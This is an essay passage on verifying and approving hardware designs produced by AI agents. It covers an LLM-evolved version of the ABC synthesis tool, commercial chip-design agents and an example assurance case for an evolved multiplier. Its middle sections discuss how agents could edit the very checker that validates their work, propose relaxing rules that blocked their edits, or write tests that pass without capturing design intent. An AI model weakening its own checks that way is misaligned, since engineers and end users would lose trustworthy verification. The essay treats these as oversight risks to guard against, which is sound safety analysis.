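The tools that produce hardware can now evolve too. In *Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools*, Yu and Ren (2026) had language models rewrite parts of ABC, an open-source program that simplifies digital logic and converts it into gates. Their copy of ABC contains more than 1.2 million lines of code. One agent plans the changes, and three others edit the separate parts that choose the order of optimisation steps, simplify the logic and match it to available gates.

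After each change, the system compiles ABC, runs it on a collection of benchmark circuits and checks that every circuit still computes the same function. It does this with ABC's own "cec" and "dsat" commands. Any mismatch ends the attempt. The same check works for circuits with memory, because the evolved code doesn't move or change their storage elements. The system measures the area and speed of the results only after these checks pass.

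On a combined measure of quality where lower is better, ordinary ABC scored 1.21, the starting version 1, and the final version 0.917. The starting version already included improvements from earlier research, so that research contributed more to the gain over ordinary ABC than the evolution did.

Each successful equivalence check proves that ABC preserved the function of one circuit, so the checks together test ABC but don't prove it correct. If an edit introduces a faulty shortcut that corrupts one circuit in 1,000, a test on 100 randomly chosen circuits would have a 90% chance of missing it, and every further edit could introduce another such fault. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, raises the same problem in Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*, where he says the key is "whether something that works in five cases works in general". At 95%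 confidence, five random successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 45%.

An engineer who uses the evolved ABC on a new circuit should therefore also check that the output is logically equivalent to the original circuit. This is usually practical, because the original is available as a reference. If the proof succeeds, faults elsewhere in ABC don't affect the logic of this result. If the solver can't finish the proof, the engineer can go back to an older version of ABC, but its output also needs checking.

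A copy of ABC that the agents can't edit should run the equivalence check. One agent worked in the directory `src/base/abci`, which in the public version of ABC also contains code for building miters and running equivalence checks. Yu and Ren don't say whether they used an untouched copy for checking. If the evolved program checked itself, an edit could in principle have damaged both the optimiser and the checker. They also don't say what happens when a check times out.

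People also did not approve each version. They stepped in only after more than ten failed attempts in a row, and the planning agent could propose relaxing rules that kept blocking useful edits, within overall safety limits. That is acceptable for research on benchmark circuits. A company using such a tool for production would need to freeze a version, record it and have someone approve it, because EASA expects companies to identify the exact revision of every tool they assess.

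### Chip-design agents in 2026

Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens dominate the market for commercial chip-design software, and all three now sell AI agents that write code, run tools and respond to the results. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) explains that established programs still test what the agents propose. When an agent suggests a change to the RTL, for example, a simulator or formal tool determines whether it passes, and the agent tries again if it fails.

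| Company and agent | Examples of its established tools | Claimed gain | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence, ChipStack | Xcelium for simulation, Jasper for formal proof | One RTL validation loop over 40 times faster | Cadence, from a deployment at Nvidia; it is not stated who measured it |
| Synopsys, AgentEngineer | Fusion Compiler for synthesis and layout | Validated RTL up to 50 times faster | Synopsys, compared with its own process without agents |
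| Siemens, Fuse | Questa for verification, Calibre for checking layouts | Library characterisation (measuring how standard gates behave) more than 10 times faster | Siemens |

These are the companies' own claims, and they measure different tasks against different baselines. The claimed gains are smaller for broader tasks. Synopsys claims a twofold gain in going from written specification to verified RTL, or up to fivefold in selected cases. Fujitsu, a Synopsys customer, reports a 10–30% improvement in writing RTL. AMD, the only evaluator Synopsys named in July, has endorsed the product but published no analysis.

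The companies' claims about autonomy also need careful reading. Cadence announced in June that its agent had reached "Level 5", its highest level, but one of its directors later told Tom's Hardware that this applied to one domain and that most of the technology was at Level 4. Anand Thiruvengadam of Synopsys said that people would still make the crucial approval decisions.

Zang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Dawn of Agentic EDA*, defend this arrangement against the objection that chips can't depend on a program that guesses. They argue that the language model only proposes designs, and the final design has to pass exact checks. Their argument holds for whatever the checks cover. But the same agents increasingly write the tests and formal properties too, and may misread the specification. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* notes that tests and proofs may satisfy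 the tools "without faithfully capturing the complete design intent".

EASA's objectives cover part of this gap. They require someone to review each test, whoever wrote it, to confirm that it suits the requirement and covers it completely. If a tool both generates tests and decides from code coverage when there are enough, EASA treats it as a verification tool that may need qualifying. An agent that writes tests until it reaches a coverage target would probably fall under this rule.

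### An assurance case for an evolved multiplier

Suppose a company makes controllers for industrial motors. Thousands of times a second, the chip multiplies the difference between the wanted and measured current by a fixed gain, and uses the result to set the motor's voltage. An optimiser has produced a smaller multiplier for this job. The assurance case for the multiplier might look like this:

| Part | Content |
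|---|---|
| Claim | For any two signed 16-bit numbers, the multiplier gives the exact product within 10 nanoseconds, with the chip between −20 °C and 85 °C and at 1.14–1.26 volts |
| Hazards | A wrong or late product could make the motor surge or run too fast |
| Constraints | Exact products, approved gates only and no feedback loops; the search can't edit the reference or the checker |
| Proof | The circuit after layout matches the reference for every input; a separate program confirms it by trying all the pairs |
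| Timing | The slowest path takes 8.6 nanoseconds with slow transistors, a hot chip and low voltage |
| Physical tests | 60 chips from three batches across the full range, then complete controllers driving a motor under sudden changes of load |
| Remaining doubt | Drift after ten years of use, and physical effects missing from the timing model |
| Approver | The company's chief safety engineer, by name, who had no part in the search |

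The claim covers only the multiplier and doesn't show that the motor is safe. A correct multiplier could receive a wrong reading from a sensor, so the company needs a larger assurance case for the whole controller, which should include a separate speed monitor as a safeguard. That case can rely on this claim without repeating the evidence.

The two checks of the logic protect against different mistakes. The solver would miss an error in the reference, such as treating signed inputs as unsigned. The other program would catch it, because it compares the circuit with ordinary computer arithmetic. At ten million pairs a second, it would test every pair of inputs in about seven minutes. 32-bit numbers have too many pairs to test this way, so the engineers would need another way to check the reference.

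Testing 60 physical chips can show whether the timing analysis was too optimistic and whether chips from different batches vary more than expected, but it can't reveal much about the logic that every chip shares. Even if all 60 pass, up to 5% of chips could fail, so the factory still needs to run its usual test on every chip.

Suppose now that the engineers proved the circuit correct before layout, but the layout software then added and resized gates to meet the timing limit, and nobody repeated the proof. The team instead offers 100 million passed tests on random inputs. The approver should refuse, because those tests would probably miss a fault that affects only a few input pairs. Restricting the circuit's use wouldn't help, since nobody knows which inputs to avoid. The team should repeat the proof and the seven-minute test on the final circuit. If the circuit is too large for either, the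 company should use the conventional multiplier.

A gap in the temperature tests may be acceptable. Suppose the 60 chips passed at temperatures up to 70 °C, but the test chamber broke before the engineers reached 85 °C. The timing analysis predicts that the chips will work at 85 °C, and the only doubt is about temperatures above 70 °C. The approver could allow production if the controller stops the motor safely when the chip gets too hot.

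If the sensor can be wrong by 2 °C, the controller should stop the motor at a reading of 68 °C to allow for that error. If the chip normally runs 25 °C hotter than the surrounding air, the controller will work only in air below about 43 °C, and the company has to tell customers this. A warning in the manual can't replace the automatic stop, because the chip can overheat on a cool day if a fan fails. Once the chamber is working again, the engineers can finish the tests and the approver can lift the restriction.

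A restriction works only when engineers can name the doubtful condition, detect it and make the machine safe before harm occurs. They can often do this for temperature and supply voltage, but not for an unknown pair of inputs.

The approver's signature should apply to one exact version of the design. The record must include the final circuit file, the versions of the optimiser and the checker, the rules in force during the search and every assumption behind the proof. If the optimiser later finds a version that is 2% smaller, the new circuit needs its own proof and signature, although the engineers may be able to reuse the hazard analysis.

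The company remains responsible for the product. EASA addresses its objectives to the applicant, the organisation seeking approval, which can't pass them on to an optimiser or its vendor. Inside the company, the approver needs the authority to stop production and should not report to the manager whose deadline depends on the decision.

### Does the evidence cost more than the design saves?

Verification takes 60–70% of a chip's development cost and schedule, according to estimates in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification*. If it takes 65% of the schedule and an optimiser makes the remaining work ten times faster, the project becomes only about 31% shorter. If the optimiser's unfamiliar design also makes verification take 50% longer, the project takes slightly longer than before.

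The usual reply is that a conventional design needs most of this evidence too, so only the extra cost counts. For an evolved replacement of an existing digital circuit, that extra cost may be small, because the original serves as the reference and the equivalence check is largely automatic. Checking early can also save money. In Yu and Ren's experiment, using language models cost about $2,400, excluding the cost of the computers. Over 90% of the language model usage went to versions of the code that worked, because the checks stopped faulty ones before the expensive measurements.

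But the extra cost isn't always small. Suppose it comes to $100,000 and the evolved multiplier saves one cent per chip. The company breaks even after ten million chips. That might suit a phone manufacturer, but a company that makes 2,000 aircraft controllers would save only $20, so it should keep the old multiplier.

Evolved designs can offer benefits besides manufacturing savings. NASA needed only a few ST5 antennas, but the second search was worthwhile because it produced an antenna for the new orbit in less than a month. An evolved design can justify expensive evidence if it does something a conventional one can't, or is ready in time when a conventional one wouldn't be. If it only does the same job with slightly fewer gates, the objection is often correct. Requiring less evidence to make the design economical would only shift the risk to the people who use the product.

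### Can reviewers judge what they approve?

An approver who can't follow an evolved circuit may approve it because the report is long, the tools show no errors and the schedule is tight. Using an independent reviewer doesn't prevent this, since that person may understand the circuit even less than its designers do.

One answer is that the approver doesn't have to judge the gates. In the motor example, the approver has to judge whether the multiplier needs to be exact, whether the temperature range is right, and whether the proof covers the circuit that the factory will make. An experienced engineer can assess all of these without knowing what gate 83 is for. A good technical director, as Neff describes, asks why each test in a plan is there, which requirement it checks, what it assumes and what would happen without it, and a team that can't answer hasn't finished its work.

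This helps less when the evidence is highly specialised. Few safety engineers could spot a mistake in the construction of a miter. The company can have specialists sign separately for the proof, the timing and the hazard analysis, but they may then miss problems that involve more than one of these areas. For instance, the person responsible for the proof might assume that the most negative 16-bit number never occurs, while the person analysing the sensors knows that a broken wire produces that value. A shared list of assumptions, each with the name of the person who confirmed it, would make the conflict much easier to see.

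The company can also measure how well its reviewers work by planting errors in practice cases, such as a proof for the wrong version of the circuit or a temperature test that stops too soon. If a reviewer finds seven out of ten, adding a second reviewer with the same success rate would raise the figure to 91%, provided that their mistakes were unrelated. But two engineers with the same training will often overlook the same things, and reviewers who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual. Still, if reviewers miss half the planted errors, their approval is weak evidence that a design is ready for production.

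The third edition of IEC 61508 should help somewhat. Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* lists more detailed requirements for people's competence and new requirements for levels of independence in safety assurance work. Neither can make reviewers admit that they lack the expertise, so a company needs to treat refusal as a normal outcome. If nobody available can assess an essential part of the case, the approver should record that as missing evidence and withhold approval, as they would for a missing proof.
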